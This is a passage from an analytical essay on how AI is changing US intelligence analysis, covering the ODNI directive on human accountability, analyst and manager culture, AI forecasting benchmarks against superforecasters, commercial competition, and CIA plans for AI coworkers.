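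The directive on AI addresses over-trust more directly than the brief did. Avril Haines, the task force's former co-chair, signed it as director of national intelligence on 17 January 2025. Intelligence staff remain responsible for any analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. They must also audit their systems and keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Making staff responsible may not be enough to prevent mistakes, however. Participants in both experiments had a stake in getting the answer right and still accepted bad advice, so an agency would need to test whether its analysts catch errors.

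The directive's future is uncertain. Its rules on risk management draw on NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. The directive also rests on statutes and an older executive order, and its rules on human responsibility have the best chance of surviving because they do not depend on NSM-25. The White House told agencies to align their policies with a new memorandum and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. In March, ODNI was already drafting a policy framework to speed AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

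### The habits of analysts and managers

Katz's third group of obstacles is analysts' habits, though several of his examples are about their managers. Analysts need basic digital skills to use the tools and explain the results to policymakers who may know even less about the technology. Training in those skills competes with training in languages, regions and traditional tradecraft, all of which still matter.

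Managers, he wrote, often stay in a post for only two or three years, while an AI project takes several years to produce results. A manager who starts one uses up time and goodwill, risks failure, and may see a successor get the credit. The CIA's purchasing process made this worse. Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months on average, and a security assessment took at least nine more. A manager could order a tool in the first week and move on before anyone had installed it. Managers in that position have good reason to be cautious, and urging them to innovate will not change the incentives.

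Analysts may also see little benefit in what the agency offers them. Katz admits that small gains may not justify the time it takes to learn a tool, and that analysts face too many products not designed for their work. He is more critical of their preference for secret sources. Analysts who wait for an intercept or a human source when the facts are already public will brief policymakers too late, though such a source may be the only way to learn what a foreign leader intends.

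In October 2020 Katz wrote that analysts were "perhaps the greatest barrier". The summary of CSIS's final report, published in January 2021, was more definite, stating that the primary obstacle "is not technology, it is culture". The difference is partly one of scope, because the summary covers the whole intelligence community, including collection and purchasing. But the report's chapter on analysis names both culture and AI's limitations as the primary obstacles. That view is closer to the brief's and better supported by the evidence, since neither document measures how much each obstacle contributed.

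I think much of the analysts' reluctance was reasonable. Katz describes them as unimpressed by the tools on offer, and it makes sense to ignore a tool that wastes your time. Habit alone would have led analysts to refuse the tools that worked too, but by 2023 the CIA was using AI for translation and to alert analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments, as Fortune reported. Their bias against open sources is harder to excuse, since a newspaper report can be useful even when the software is bad.

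Katz proposed letting individual units try the tools that suited them and spreading whatever worked. Recommendation 10 in the final report was a concrete version of this idea, an "AI-OSINT Red Cell" in the CIA's Directorate of Analysis. A small team with good tools, data scientists and open sources would work on a real problem, such as foreign disinformation, and use its results to win over sceptics. This is the best of the cultural remedies because the tools must be shown to work. But CSIS suggested choosing a problem that suited AI, and success with disinformation would do little to persuade an analyst whose subject leaves few public traces.

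Recommendation 12 was to make foreign science and technology a core analytic discipline and to place its specialists in country units. The main purpose was to understand rivals' technology, but the change would also put more technically literate people beside political and military analysts. In 2026 the White House ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US interests, without specifying where the specialists should work.

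The agencies have also made open sources easier to use. The CIA's OSIRIS tool uses language models to summarize large amounts of public material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot, according to another article in The Cipher Brief. Federal News Network reports that a new unclassified standard for citing open sources, which covers AI-generated reporting, has replaced a non-public document from 2017. With a shared way to cite such material, analysts have one fewer practical reason to leave it out.

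The new presidential memorandum called for an AI curriculum within 120 days. Ratcliffe promised that the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course, which answers Katz's complaint that leaders did not tolerate failure. Ratcliffe also said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and was moving towards finishing most purchases within that time. The number of acquisitions does not show how many of the tools analysts use, or whether they help.

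The risks also vary a good deal by task. An agency can cancel a disappointing search tool fairly cheaply, but a President may act on a mistaken assessment before anyone corrects it. SCSP (2024) urged managers to automate parts of the analytic process while keeping strict standards, and cited the review process as an example of high human redundancy. Some reviewers surely are redundant, but reviewers are also the people most likely to notice that an analyst has accepted a machine's mistake. An agency should find out how many of these mistakes reviewers catch before it removes any of them from the process.

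## The analyst of 2030 and the practice of 2026

Katz began the CSIS brief with a picture of what the agencies might gain by overcoming these obstacles. The analyst of 2030 looks back at the analyst of 2020 "with incredulity and even pity". Software gives this analyst an almost continuous view of the target country and quickly combines secret and public data, so policymakers get fast, detailed answers. The analyst of 2020 has several queues of reports to read and can't see all the data together. Pressed for time, that analyst relies on a few trusted secret sources and delivers a "good enough" product more or less on schedule.

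Katz admits that both pictures are exaggerated. The picture of 2030 also depends on the United States investing "now", meaning in 2020. The agencies hire slowly and lose few people, so Katz expected many analysts of 2020 to still be working there in 2030. Investment therefore had to include training as well as software.

The agencies have met part of this condition. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of an April 2026 conference, the Defense Intelligence Agency completed its latest purchase under a flexible contracting authority in only 40 days. But private companies made the most important investment, in large language models, and they sell to almost anyone. An agency can now buy much of the technology Katz imagined without gaining the lead over rivals he hoped for.

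### Which questions machines can answer

Katz expected machines to help most with establishing what is happening, because the difficulty there is the amount of data. That expectation has held up fairly well, and the soldiers in the deepCOM experiment gained most on short factual questions.

Katz also expected machines to help assess impact, since they can detect and measure changes. But assessing impact also means identifying causes, where Katz thought machines were weak. If grain exports from country X fall by a third after strikers close a port, software can measure the fall from shipping data, while the analyst still has to work out how much of it came from the strike and how much from a bad harvest.

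Katz left the "why" to people because it takes knowledge of history and of leaders' motives. That reason is less convincing now that language models can draw on a great deal of history and suggest a dozen motives for a general's behaviour in seconds. Choosing among those motives is harder. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that models create many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts who share them may spread an illusion of understanding. Nobody may ever learn the general's real motive, so it is hard to score a model's explanations or to train it to give better ones. Katz may have been right to leave the "why" to people, but the best reason today is that explanations are hard to check.

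Katz considered explaining the implications for US policy the analyst's "unique strength". This is the weakest part of the forecast, and he gives little argument for it. In the University of New Hampshire study, explaining relevance and implications was among the things the models did best. An analyst who briefs the same officials every week may know of worries they have that no document records. This is a real advantage, but it comes from access and not from a kind of reasoning that machines lack.

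In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe set a different limit on AI, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA). His claim is about who should have authority, so it would still apply if a model could explain the consequences of each path better than any analyst.

### Forecasting, where the answers can be scored

Katz expected machines to get better at judging the outlook as they learned to identify the causes of events. He also suggested that software using public data "could supplement or even substitute for" analysts in long-range political and economic forecasting, where the agencies had a mixed record. In its final report, CSIS asked for estimates from prediction markets and for tournaments between people and machines (recommendations 13 and 14). In a prediction market, people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

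Forecasting is the easiest part of Katz's picture to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. As Epoch AI explains, the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Software generates "dataset" questions from data series such as share prices and records of political violence. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern single events.

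The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For each question, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who forecast an 80 percent chance of a coup would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had scored 0.101 and that superforecasters were still modestly ahead.

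By July 2026 that lead had largely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

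Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes its own search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. Katz imagined separate tools doing most of these steps, with an analyst directing them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, rarely updated them, and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates statistically from those forecasts and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

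Good Judgment also asks whether the machines are forecasting at all or mostly repeating market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices by August. The superforecasters' median had not done so either, so this does not show that people are better. The question matters to an intelligence agency because no public market will offer a price on whether a particular colonel in country X is about to defect, and an analyst needs to know how well the system forecasts without a market price.

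Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest with current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
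| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' "large margin" in these contests, but there was no such margin in 2026. Four individual professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency that bought a forecasting system without checking its record could do much worse than these results suggest.

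In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) wrote in August that he had changed his mind since 2025 and now thought AI was close to top human performance. He works with a company that makes forecasting systems, but the published scores support his view. Katz's suggestion that software might substitute for analysts now looks realistic for ordinary forecasting questions.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, though, such as what will happen if they impose sanctions or send an aircraft carrier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these as a remaining challenge for AI. They are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. This leaves more room for human judgment on implications than one might infer from the leaderboards. Good results on ordinary questions are also weak evidence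 that machines have learned why things happen, which Katz expected to come first. A system can forecast well from past frequencies and market prices without a good account of causes.

The public tournaments resemble what CSIS wanted, except that the competitors work from public information. An agency could learn more by giving the same questions to analysts with secret reports and to an AI system without them. If the system did as well as the analysts, policymakers would have reason to ask what the secret reports had added to the analysts' forecasts.

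### Competition from outside the agencies

Katz's second prediction was that good public data and commercial satellite images and signals intelligence would let any well-equipped organization cover current events as well as the agencies, faster and at a fraction of the cost. The agencies would gain little by being a slightly better "classified CNN". Their value would come from secret sources and from experienced analysts who could explain causes, prospects and implications. The final report went further, saying that private organizations might beat the agencies on accuracy and relevance.

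There is some evidence for this. *Agile Analysis* (Schlickenmaier, 2023) noted that commercial imagery led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022. In 2026 The Cipher Brief reported that dozens of defence technology companies were testing AI-enabled capabilities in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, hoping to sell proven analytic tools to governments. It also said that the agencies' share of the information reaching decision-makers was "rapidly shrinking". That share would shrink even if the agencies' work were improving, because there is so much more information from other sources. A better test would be to give policymakers commercial and agency assessments of the same events, without saying which was which, and check later which were right.

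Ratcliffe's examples from 2026 support the other half of the prediction, that secret sources would keep their value. He credited the CIA with the intelligence that let American forces capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, when the opportunity lasted only minutes. He also said only the CIA could have carried out the search for an American airman shot down over Iran. A CIA director has every reason to praise the agency, but it is hard to see how a company relying on public data could have done either. Both examples concern where somebody was, which is a question about what is happening. Katz expected the agencies to lose their advantage on such questions, and he probably underestimated how often somebody is hiding the important facts.

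Expert judgment is a weaker advantage for the agencies because companies can hire the experts. Bruce Frost, a recently retired CIA executive who spoke at the April conference, is now vice president of intelligence at Rhombus Power. Companies can also buy the same language models and forecasting systems. Secret collection is therefore the hardest advantage to copy, yet *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) observes that work on improving intelligence with AI has concentrated on analysis.

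Katz also saw an opportunity in public data. The agencies could use it to publish unclassified assessments for police forces, foreign governments, companies and the public. These would reach readers who never see secret reports, but the agencies would be competing with companies in the area where he thought those companies were strongest.

### What the CIA does now and what it plans

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a rare public account of how the agency uses AI. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes the projects as tests in areas such as data processing and translation, so the number is better evidence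 of how much the CIA is experimenting than of what analysts use every day.

Accounts of the report differ. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted", while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it involved no people. An attendee's account, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), places it in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. If so, the report probably passed on information from a source without assessing what it meant. Automating such a report would be useful but well within what Katz expected machines to do.

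The rest of Ellis's account covered plans to put AI "coworkers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They would sort information, point out trends, edit drafts and check them against tradecraft standards. They would also help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a conclusion is hard to separate from thinking. Katz had suggested using machine drafts mainly for routine news summaries.

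Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. That could be as late as 2036, so the analyst of 2030 may have an AI assistant but not yet a team. SCSP says the change should let officers spend less time on routine sifting and more on critical thinking, mentoring and difficult judgments, the same benefit Katz calls strategic bandwidth.

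Ellis also raised a risk that Katz had not discussed. He said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers. He named no company, but Anthropic had recently refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which Anthropic challenged in court. An agency could therefore lose a model because of a supplier's rules or its own government's decision. A second supplier helps in both cases, but analysts would have to test the replacement and learn its weaknesses, perhaps during a crisis.

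### How much to delegate

Two articles in *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026 approach the division of labour differently. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as work that policymakers have already delegated. They cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on intelligence officers to observe the world and make sense of it for them. An analyst who gives that work to a model delegates it again. On this view, it seems safest to hand over tasks whose results the analyst can check and explain to the policymaker.

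In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, worries more about moving too slowly. He argues that generative AI is adding to the pressure for radical change in how the agencies work, and warns that they could become obsolete before they realize it. He proposes investments and policy changes for the whole craft of intelligence, not just analysis. This points towards redesigning the work around software, whereas Katz mostly added tools to the existing process. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agency could redesign the process and still make a named analyst answer for each judgment.

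Other proposals would change the product too. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests replacing the finished report with a searchable record of the analyst's work, including the explanations considered and the weaknesses of the sources. Reviewers would find this valuable, but a President who now gets a single page is unlikely to search a log. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes that people and machines collect, analyse and distribute intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence. Wayne McCool, another retired CIA executive, wants analysts to experiment freely with AI while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. It would be difficult to combine his proposal with simultaneous distribution, because somebody has to review the output before policymakers receive it.
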